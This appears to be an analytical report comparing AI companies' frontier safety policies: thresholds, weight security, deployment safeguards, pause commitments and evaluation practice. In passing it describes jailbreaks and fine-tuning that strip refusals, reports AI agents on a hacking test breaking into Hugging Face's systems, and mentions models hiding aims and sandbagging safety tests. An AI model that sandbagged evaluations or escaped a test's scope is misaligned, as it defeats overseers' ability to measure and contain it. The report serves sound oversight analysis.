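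The evidence was strong, though it didn't match that wording in every respect. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. It is debatable whether these results amount to "many" hardened critical systems, the wording OpenAI repeated in September 2026. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which seems right given Astra's attacks on the browser.

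In the same month, OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement. One of the tests used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which was below the threshold for High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in that category eleven weeks later. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Both GPT-6.2 models were also rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model that had improved on some results and worsened on others since earlier models, with no distinct jump.

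OpenAI kept its definition of Critical cyber ability as its models caught up with it, while Anthropic has rewritten several of its thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming very hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and version 3.4 has no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher.

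The research threshold in version 3.4 is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic counts two years' progress in one year as doubling, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling criterion doesn't apply when AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them. It wants to identify the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and admits that this has been hard to define.

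Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to show how it was dealing with the risk of misaligned goals once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 still covers that risk, through a separate threshold for AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough independence to carry out sabotage. A company's systems can meet that description well before its models can do all its research. Anthropic also concedes that it may make sense to add earlier or more measurable thresholds for automated research.

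The biological thresholds changed too. The lower one still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one now concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs instead of state programmes, and the test is whether the model can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must be able to cause at least as much harm as COVID-19, and the baseline for comparison is the best AI models of 2023.

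Version 3.4 has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. It also has none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic had marked them for investigation in 2025. OpenAI declared its first Critical model in that area eight weeks after version 3.4 took effect.

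## Protecting model weights and preventing misuse after release

METR points out that deployment mitigations, such as refusals, monitoring and user checks, work only while the developer controls the weights. A thief can remove or avoid these measures. Developers teach a model to refuse by adjusting its weights, so anyone with a copy can adjust them back. Monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, which the thief doesn't use. A stolen model is also cheap to run. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND thought it might be possible to work that out from the weights.

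Weight security also depends on deployment mitigations, though less completely. Attackers can train an imitation of a model on the answers its public service gives. RAND counts this technique, called distillation, as a way to steal a model. xAI accordingly lists defences against large-scale copying of its models' reasoning as a security measure. Guarding the weights achieves little if a simple jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) can extract weapons advice from the public service, because attackers then don't need to steal the weights.

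### RAND's security levels

Several companies describe their security in terms that RAND developed. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover, and estimated which attackers could use each. It used these estimates to define five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. Level 1 stops only amateurs. The other four levels are as follows.

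| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND says it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
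| 4 | most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of which the top states can run over a hundred a year | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| 5 | most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | a completely isolated network; eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Level 2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

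The experts largely agreed on what levels 1 and 2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND offers its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a standard, so a company that cites a level in its policy is stating a goal that nobody has certified it meets.

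### The companies' security tiers

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. The version of its policy that METR quoted in December 2025 recommends level 2 for models that reach its thresholds for biological and other weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, it recommends level 4, but adds that the whole field must take this on. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) states in a footnote that the company adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures. Google DeepMind (2025) recommends the levels as a minimum for the whole field and notes that some of its own practices may exceed them.

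Anthropic's policy of May 2025 instead names the attackers. For models past its lower biological threshold, it requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which must protect against criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. The standard excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasons that these attackers are already so capable that the model shouldn't add much to the harm they can do. It expected the standard to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees.

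Microsoft sets security by risk level. It promises measures that protect High models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and its strongest security for Critical models, though it says the practices needed for Critical models still need work. Those practices will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth out of the network that holds the weights. RAND's list for level 4 includes a measure similar to the bandwidth limits.

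G42's four levels are harder to tell apart. At level 2, theft should be highly unlikely even for state-sponsored organisations, which is a much bolder goal than RAND's level 2. Levels 3 and 4 both call for security that resists concerted attempts with state support. Level 3 also covers algorithmic secrets, which the wording of level 4 omits, so on a literal reading the top level protects slightly less. (Such secrets are hard to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.)

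xAI and Cohere don't tie their security to a threshold. xAI states that it has already implemented standards sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Cohere describes general corporate controls, such as multifactor authentication and penetration testing, with tighter limits on access to unreleased weights. The advantage is that these controls don't wait for a test to detect danger. But neither company says in the passages METR quotes that security will rise as its models become more dangerous.

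### A crime group and an insider

The table shows how far each company's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, commits the company to stopping two attempts to steal a model's weights. In one, an organised crime group tries to break in and take them. In the other, a disgruntled researcher who works with the weights every day tries to leave with a copy. Both cases assume that the model has crossed the company's biological threshold, or would have if the company had one.

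| Company | Organised crime group | Researcher with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | covered by name | excluded |
| Microsoft | most such groups covered | covered as an insider threat |
| G42 | covered by name | perhaps covered, as a "malicious individual" |
| Magic | theft to be "extremely difficult" for non-state actors | not named |
| xAI | covered as a non-state actor | not named |
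| Google DeepMind | beyond the recommended level 2 | beyond the recommended level 2 |
| Cohere | not named | insider threats listed among the risks its controls address |
| Meta | not named | not named, but access limited to a core team or a few experts |
| Nvidia | not named | not named, but access initially limited to essential personnel |
| OpenAI, Amazon | not named | not named |
| Naver | no weight security in METR's count | no weight security in METR's count |

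METR lists eleven companies as having security measures for model weights, but only five of them commit to stopping criminal groups from stealing the weights. Even fewer address theft by researchers who already have access. Microsoft and Cohere mention insider threats without excluding people with access, though Cohere describes only what its controls are designed to do.

The crime group could also bribe the researcher. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among its 38 methods. Anthropic's standard covers the group but excludes employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, so the standard presumably doesn't cover this theft.

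Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It explained the change in the changelog to its current policy. The danger at its lower biological threshold comes from many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. It adds that few employees could steal the model.

That may be right about the odds, but one thief can supply many people by publishing the weights. RAND cites leaks of Meta and Mistral models, and counts at least one as the irreversible loss of a model that was among the best of its time. A developer can't recall published weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. The same objection applies to Anthropic's exclusion of the most capable states, which may not need the model but could still leak it.

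Companies that name no attacker aren't necessarily less secure. OpenAI requires six practices for models at its High threshold, including layered defences and audits. Amazon describes isolated networks, encrypted storage, hardware security tokens and computing nodes with "confidential computing" properties, which protect data even while a chip is processing it. RAND put confidential computing at level 4 and wrote in mid-2024 that it was not yet ready for production. This doesn't place Amazon at level 4, because thieves look for the weakest point and strong encryption doesn't protect against a bribed employee. It is therefore hard to tell from a list of controls which attackers a company could stop.

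xAI poses the opposite problem, since it states the result and METR's excerpt contains few of the measures behind it. Outsiders can check little of this. In an undated talk on data centre security, *Security*, the speaker remarked that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which would fall short of even RAND's level 2.

### How companies show that deployment safeguards work

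All twelve policies in METR's December survey include deployment mitigations, and the techniques are similar. The policies differ more in whether the company must show that the techniques work before releasing a model.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 has the most detailed requirements. For a model that needs the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to meet seven criteria:

1. map the ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
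2. build several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses;
3. have testers attack the system and show that realistic attackers would be very unlikely to get dangerous help consistently;
4. find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they don't meaningfully add to the danger;
5. state in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and keep checking it;
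6. decide which trusted users may have a version with weaker safeguards, and protect that version in other ways;
7. document how the model will meet the same criteria on a partner's systems.

The third criterion is the closest to a measurable threshold, but Anthropic did not set a number of testing hours or a failure rate. It explained that a fair threshold depends on other safeguards, such as how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. That makes sense, because a weak refusal matters less if monitoring catches the user within minutes. The criterion also covers only help that greatly increases an attacker's abilities "relative to other available tools", so it could become easier to meet as those tools improve.

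OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm. For each one, it chooses specific safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a level each must reach. For instance, if the worry is a novice asking for help with a failed experiment, the safeguard might be a filter that blocks answers to such requests, measured by the share of test requests it catches. In principle, this is the easiest of the three approaches to check. But OpenAI sets no required levels in the passage METR quotes, so a reader of the policy alone can't tell whether the filter has to catch 80% of requests or 99.9%.

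Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which its 2025 framework defines as an assessable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an appropriate level. Staff develop it alongside the safeguards. For a model past a misuse threshold, an internal body must find the safety case adequate before outsiders can use the model. For a model past an AI research threshold, the rule also applies to large-scale use inside the company, where such a model could do harm without being released.

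The safety case can take several things into account:

- how much the safeguards reduce the risk;
- how likely someone is to get round them;
- how widely the model will be available;
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models;
- whether other companies' models offer the same ability with weaker safeguards.

A short record of misuse is poor evidence about rare catastrophes, especially when the ability is new. The comparison with other companies is a bigger problem because one careless release can lower the standard for everyone, as it can when thresholds are measured against rivals' models. Weight security has the same problem, since the framework lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

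Some of the remaining policies set a goal but give little detail on how to prove it has been met. Microsoft commits to reducing a model's risk to medium. G42 aims to prevent even a determined attacker from reliably extracting weapons advice, and under Naver's policy, the company should deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective. Amazon mostly lists techniques, but it also promises to test a model again after applying them. xAI's approach is to find the steps where would-be attackers usually get stuck and block help with those.

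Other companies only list techniques. Magic gave two examples, refusals and output monitoring, and promised a full set later. Cohere lists blocklists, filters, human review and explanations of the model's outputs, though the explanations would do little to stop someone with bad intentions. Nvidia limits retraining within its own NeMo software. A company can satisfy a list by switching on a filter, even one that catches very little. The approaches of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an advantage because a filter can be in place and still be judged inadequate, although each company makes that judgment itself.

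### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is called open-weight release. Users then have everything a thief would have, and most deployment mitigations stop working. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that this makes use and misuse harder to monitor than when people can reach a model only through its developer's service. It also suggests that a model's size affects how well takedown requests work, since large models are more likely to need commercial data centres.

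Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its red-teaming criterion may be impossible to meet for published weights, because further training probably removes the safeguards easily. One safeguard on Amazon's list, removing dangerous material from the training data, still applies when someone else has the weights. A jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model never had, although someone with the weights could retrain the model on the missing material.

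Once the weights are public, guarding the developer's own copy is pointless. So RAND argues that developers should base the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Meta's policy comes closest to this. Meta doesn't release a model at its High risk level until mitigations have brought it down to Moderate. At Moderate, the safeguards and security Meta applies depend on how it plans to release the model.

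The weak point in Meta's rule is the step from High to Moderate. If refusal training lowers a model's rating and Meta then publishes the weights, users could undo the training and return the model to High risk. The rule prevents this only if Meta's rating accounts for how users could modify the model, and the passages METR quotes don't show whether it does.

Google DeepMind allows more room for judgement. A model past a threshold would normally need the recommended security level, but the company can decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Deployment mitigations must still bring the risk of misuse down to an acceptable level. This should be very hard to show for a dangerous open-weight model, since the company warns in its framework that releasing weights may allow people to remove safeguards. The easiest argument would be that equally capable models are already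 public, which would again make the outcome depend on the least careful developer.

### Changes in 2026

Anthropic has since separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026.

| Model's ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
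|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | restrictions that are hard to jailbreak; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
| Automating AI research | ambitious security research projects; logs of all critical AI development, analysed with AI | roughly level 4, plus controls on every insider up to the chief executive |

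In 2025 Anthropic required a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to be secured against state-level thieves, whatever other companies did. It now recommends such security but won't commit to it unilaterally. It argues that the danger depends on all developers, and that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Google DeepMind had already taken a similar position on level 4 security.

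The argument is stronger for pausing than for security. A company that guards its weights can keep developing, although level 4 security would slow it down and cost a lot. Security also matters most when one company is ahead, because no one else has a similar model to steal. Anthropic partly accepts this. If it has clear evidence that it leads all competitors at its highest research threshold, it commits to requiring a strong argument that the risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations.

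Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about its safeguards. This leaves room for better methods but makes it harder for outsiders to point to a missing control.

Anthropic describes the ASL-3 protections it has in place for current models. They include classifiers, which are separate systems that screen for dangerous content, and Anthropic promises to keep these at least as robust as the first version it deployed. They also include exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and some security controls that the policy doesn't specify. Anthropic must describe its safeguards and their effectiveness in public risk reports every three to six months, and report noteworthy departures from what it described. Readers can therefore follow changes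 over time, although Anthropic may redact sensitive details.

Google DeepMind revised its policy in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version adds a stricter "Security Level 2+" but still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The name suggests less protection than RAND's level 3, which is meant to withstand crime syndicates and insiders.

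In 2025, Google DeepMind could accept the risk of a model past a misuse threshold "if, for example," it met the conditions on safeguards and security, which left room for other grounds. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) drops "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. But the revision also adds a way to meet the security condition by letting the company judge its security adequate on the basis of "mitigations already in place".

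## Promises to halt deployment or development

A company that halts deployment keeps a model from its users but may go on training it, while one that halts development stops the training too. METR says that withholding a poorly protected model prevents the misuse that would occur if many people could use it. But training a dangerous model further is risky even if no outsider ever uses it, because someone might steal the weights. METR adds that developers can detect and deal with some problems only during training, such as a model that hides aims of its own.

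Halting development also hurts a company more than halting deployment, because the company falls behind rivals that keep training. A company that only withholds a finished model can release it once the safeguards are ready.

Under its first framework, which METR quoted in March 2025, OpenAI could not release a model that was still at "high" risk after safeguards, but it could continue developing it. Among the policies METR added that month, Amazon's and Naver's had rules about release but none about training, while Magic's had only a rule about training.

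### What triggers a halt and what ends it

The table summarises seven companies' clauses as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Company | Trigger | What stops | What ends or avoids the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic can't apply at once | use of the released model; training of equally capable models | the safeguards, or interim measures that give the same assurance |
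| OpenAI | a model in development reaches Critical | further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Meta | a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | development (release stops earlier, at High) | adequate mitigations, or proof of other barriers to the catastrophe |
| Microsoft | a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | development and deployment | better mitigation practices |
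| G42 | it can't reach the required level of deployment safeguards, or of security | deployment is "restricted"; for security, further development pauses | not stated |
| Amazon | a model past a critical threshold is still dangerous after safeguards | release only | additional safeguards |
| Magic | its tests for dangerous abilities aren't ready in time, or a danger passes a "red line" | development | finished tests, or a contained danger |

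Anthropic's clause had the most steps. The company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for certain subjects or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. No other company promised this in METR's entries on halting.

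G42's clause follows METR's reasoning most closely, because it ties release to deployment safeguards and training to security. However, "restricted" deployment could mean fewer users rather than none. Amazon's rule on release is firmer, but the passages METR quotes would not stop Amazon from training a model it can't make safe.

Meta pauses development while it investigates whether another barrier would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again, possibly at a lower level of risk. This is reasonable because a model can help with every step Meta thought of but not with an essential step it missed. It also means Meta may rewrite its criteria while a valuable model is on hold pending the result.

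Read literally, OpenAI's 2025 framework would end the halt once the company had specified the safeguards, even if it had not built them. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI presumably meant that they must be built too. The company had not yet written a standard for Critical models, but expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

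Only the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI name a decision-maker. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse it. At both companies, the person who would have to order a halt is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

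### Different passages, same mark

METR marks Google DeepMind for both halting deployment and halting development on the basis of one passage, which it quotes twice. The passage lists conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment". This implies that the company would stop if a model failed the conditions, but the passage doesn't promise that. The implication became stronger in April 2026, when Google DeepMind reworded the conditions as requirements.

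Of the eight policies that METR counts as providing for a halt in development, six expressly commit the company to stop and specify when. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's, whose single sentence on pausing does not specify what would trigger it.

METR's choice of passages can also make a policy look weaker than it is. To support OpenAI's mark on halting deployment, METR quotes a procedure in which advisers make recommendations and leadership decides. OpenAI's clearer rule, that it won't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, appears under capability thresholds instead.

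### Exceptions for competitors

Some policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them. METR's entries on halting include Google DeepMind's version of this exception, which says security can count as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. The entries leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's exceptions, which readers would need in order to judge how firm the promises are.

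Anthropic's exception to its promise to pause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to the 2023 policy, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI itself would help with the defence. The second version required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could meet that description, so the promise to pause that METR recorded in December 2025 was already conditional.

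OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements, but only if it:

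- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless, because a second poorly protected model adds less risk if people can already get dangerous help from one. The third requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than its rival's, so the minimum depends on how strong the rival's are. Since OpenAI halts when a model lacks the required safeguards, lowering the requirement can also end the halt.

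### Anthropic withdraws its pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. It had previously described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund point out, the new version removes that language. Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment, but only in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

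1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

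In a third situation, a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic then promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The most likely situation falls between the first two, with several companies close together and at least one careless. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that situation. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the listed situations applies.

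"Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automating AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have paused if it couldn't protect a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections for such a model, but it doesn't promise to stop if they fail. Williams and Freund think it's unclear whether the company would pause in that case.

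Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances to make its models safer. Anthropic described the changes in that version as mostly clarifications, and this addition doesn't oblige it to do anything. The three situations are worded the same in version 3.4 as in 3.0. But Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice since February, which changes when its remaining promises to delay apply.

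If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the decision. The company must also publish its reasoning, including how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. The policy therefore requires an explanation rather than a pause when pausing would hurt Anthropic most.

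### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, such as security at RAND's level 5.

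These reasons support the change to different degrees. A rule triggered by test results works badly if the tests can't settle the question, but Anthropic had handled this by applying the safeguards whenever it was unsure, and could have kept doing so. The third reason applies to security but much less to halting. Any company can stop training by itself, but it may not be able to do so and remain among the leaders, which seems to have been the main concern. Semafor reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

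Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The accusation is too strong if judged by the policy's text alone, because the policy had an exception for competitors and Anthropic was free to revise it. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had given the impression that the pause was binding and hadn't corrected people who believed it was.

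Their view of the new version improved as they studied it. They argue that if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate safeguards, it had to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last option. Using the exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. They add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

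However, Anthropic still has an incentive to play down added risk. It can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with others, although the board and the trust must now approve. Williams and Freund also regret the loss of the pause as a signal, because a leading company that stopped work would attract far more attention than one that published a report calling the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. They suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

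To be accurate, METR's entry for Anthropic would now have to state that Anthropic will delay a model capable of automating AI research if the company is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. In other cases, Anthropic would consider a pause. METR would also have to remove the passage about withdrawing models and deleting weights. Even so, Anthropic would probably keep both marks, leaving the counts at nine and eight, because METR has accepted much vaguer statements.

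### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by suspending some uses of its frontier models in research. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. No capability threshold triggered this pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

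On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. Its largest planned training run of this kind was also on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise took effect. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra had done so until 1 September, after it had strengthened its safeguards. If the promise took effect only with that conclusion, OpenAI never had to halt. If a serious suspicion is enough, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development on 7 August, but some training continued. The clause doesn't address a suspected Critical model. OpenAI's response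 still served the rule's purpose fairly well, since it tightened security first and let work resume only under the new controls.

OpenAI had promised to update its framework and expected to finish before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was still rewriting the framework, eleven days after it had begun to treat Astra as possibly Critical.

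The episode is also evidence about Anthropic's argument. OpenAI slowed down without any promise from its rivals to do the same. It reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covered. Even so, it released Astra within weeks and a successor in November. One company can evidently manage a short pause alone, but a pause of many months, which Anthropic's old policy could have required, would be much harder.

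### The value of a promise a company can withdraw

No outsider has to agree before a company removes a halting clause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and the leadership decides. A count of the policies that contain a halting clause therefore shows what companies were willing to promise on a certain date, but is a poor guide to what they will do when stopping becomes expensive.

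A promise to halt can still influence a company while it lasts. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content, because it needed them to meet its ASL-3 standard. The prospect of being unable to release a model was useful even though Anthropic never had to pause fully. Because the policy was public, critics could also compare the old and new texts and see that the promise had been withdrawn.

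The clauses are linked, however. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worry that others will use its change as an excuse to weaken their own. The exceptions for competitors link the clauses more directly. If one developer builds a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, OpenAI may be able to lower its requirements, and Anthropic's second promise to delay no longer applies. Because the same event can weaken several of the eight policies with a rule on halting development, together they offer less protection than eight independent policies would.

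OpenAI has since proposed shared rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI's reasoning resembles Anthropic's, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it.

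## How policies say models will be tested and who checks the company

A promise to halt is useful only if the company's tests find the danger and someone makes sure the company acts on the result. Elicitation appears in seven of the twelve policies, fewer than any other of METR's common elements. All twelve have provisions for accountability and for updating the policy, but those provisions have little in common.

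### Bringing out a model's full ability

Suppose a model reaches a capability threshold if it scores 60% on a set of laboratory questions. One tester uses the released version, which refuses some questions, and accepts its first answer to the rest. It scores 45%. Another tester uses a version that doesn't refuse, lets it search the web and run code, gives it more time to reason, and keeps the best of several answers. It scores 70%. A patient attacker might also get the higher score, so a company that ran only the weaker test could release a dangerous model while believing it was below the threshold.

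METR describes how testers can make a model more capable, in addition to removing its refusals. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on the task, improve the prompts, add tools or allow more computing while the model works on an answer.

The seven policies differ in whose efforts the test has to match. The table follows the passages in METR's December 2025 edition.

| Company | What the test should match | Techniques named |
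|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | realistic attackers, assuming jailbreaks and theft of the weights | removing safety training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, expert prompts |
| OpenAI | the high end of what attackers in its threat model could do | a version that almost never refuses, the highest settings, the best available scaffolding |
| Microsoft | the resources of the attackers in each threat model | fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, several agents working together |
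| Meta | a particular attacker using current tools, possibly allowing for cost | tools and scaffolding |
| G42 | not stated | prompting, fine-tuning, tools; tests in Arabic or Hindi for models in those languages |
| Google DeepMind | systems that people will probably build with the model | scaffolding and unspecified "augmentations" |
| Amazon | the "outer bounds" of the model's ability | none |

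(Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through many steps.)

Anthropic's standard was the most demanding. Its researchers had to show that, even with enough resources to estimate what a realistic attacker would achieve, they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. But Anthropic had to decide for itself what "realistic" meant, which weakened the standard. Its first policy had used numbers instead, including a rule about spending 1% of computing on elicitation and a sixfold buffer between current models and the threshold. Anthropic dropped these numbers in October 2024 because specific methods go out of date and the science could not support a precise buffer.

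In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially understated its models' abilities, and it began to track such omissions. Outsiders reading only the policy would have assumed that the tests used these techniques.

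OpenAI's approach deals better with improvements made after testing. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because people will find better scaffolding and prompts once the model is in use, so a score just under the threshold shouldn't be enough to clear a model. However, OpenAI doesn't set a safety margin. It says it takes the uncertainty into account, which leaves the size of the allowance to its own judgement. In GPT-6 Astra's biology tests, it counted refusals as correct answers, which allowed for one source of error but not for better tools in the future.

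OpenAI also plans for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. If a model does this, the company will either find a way to overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

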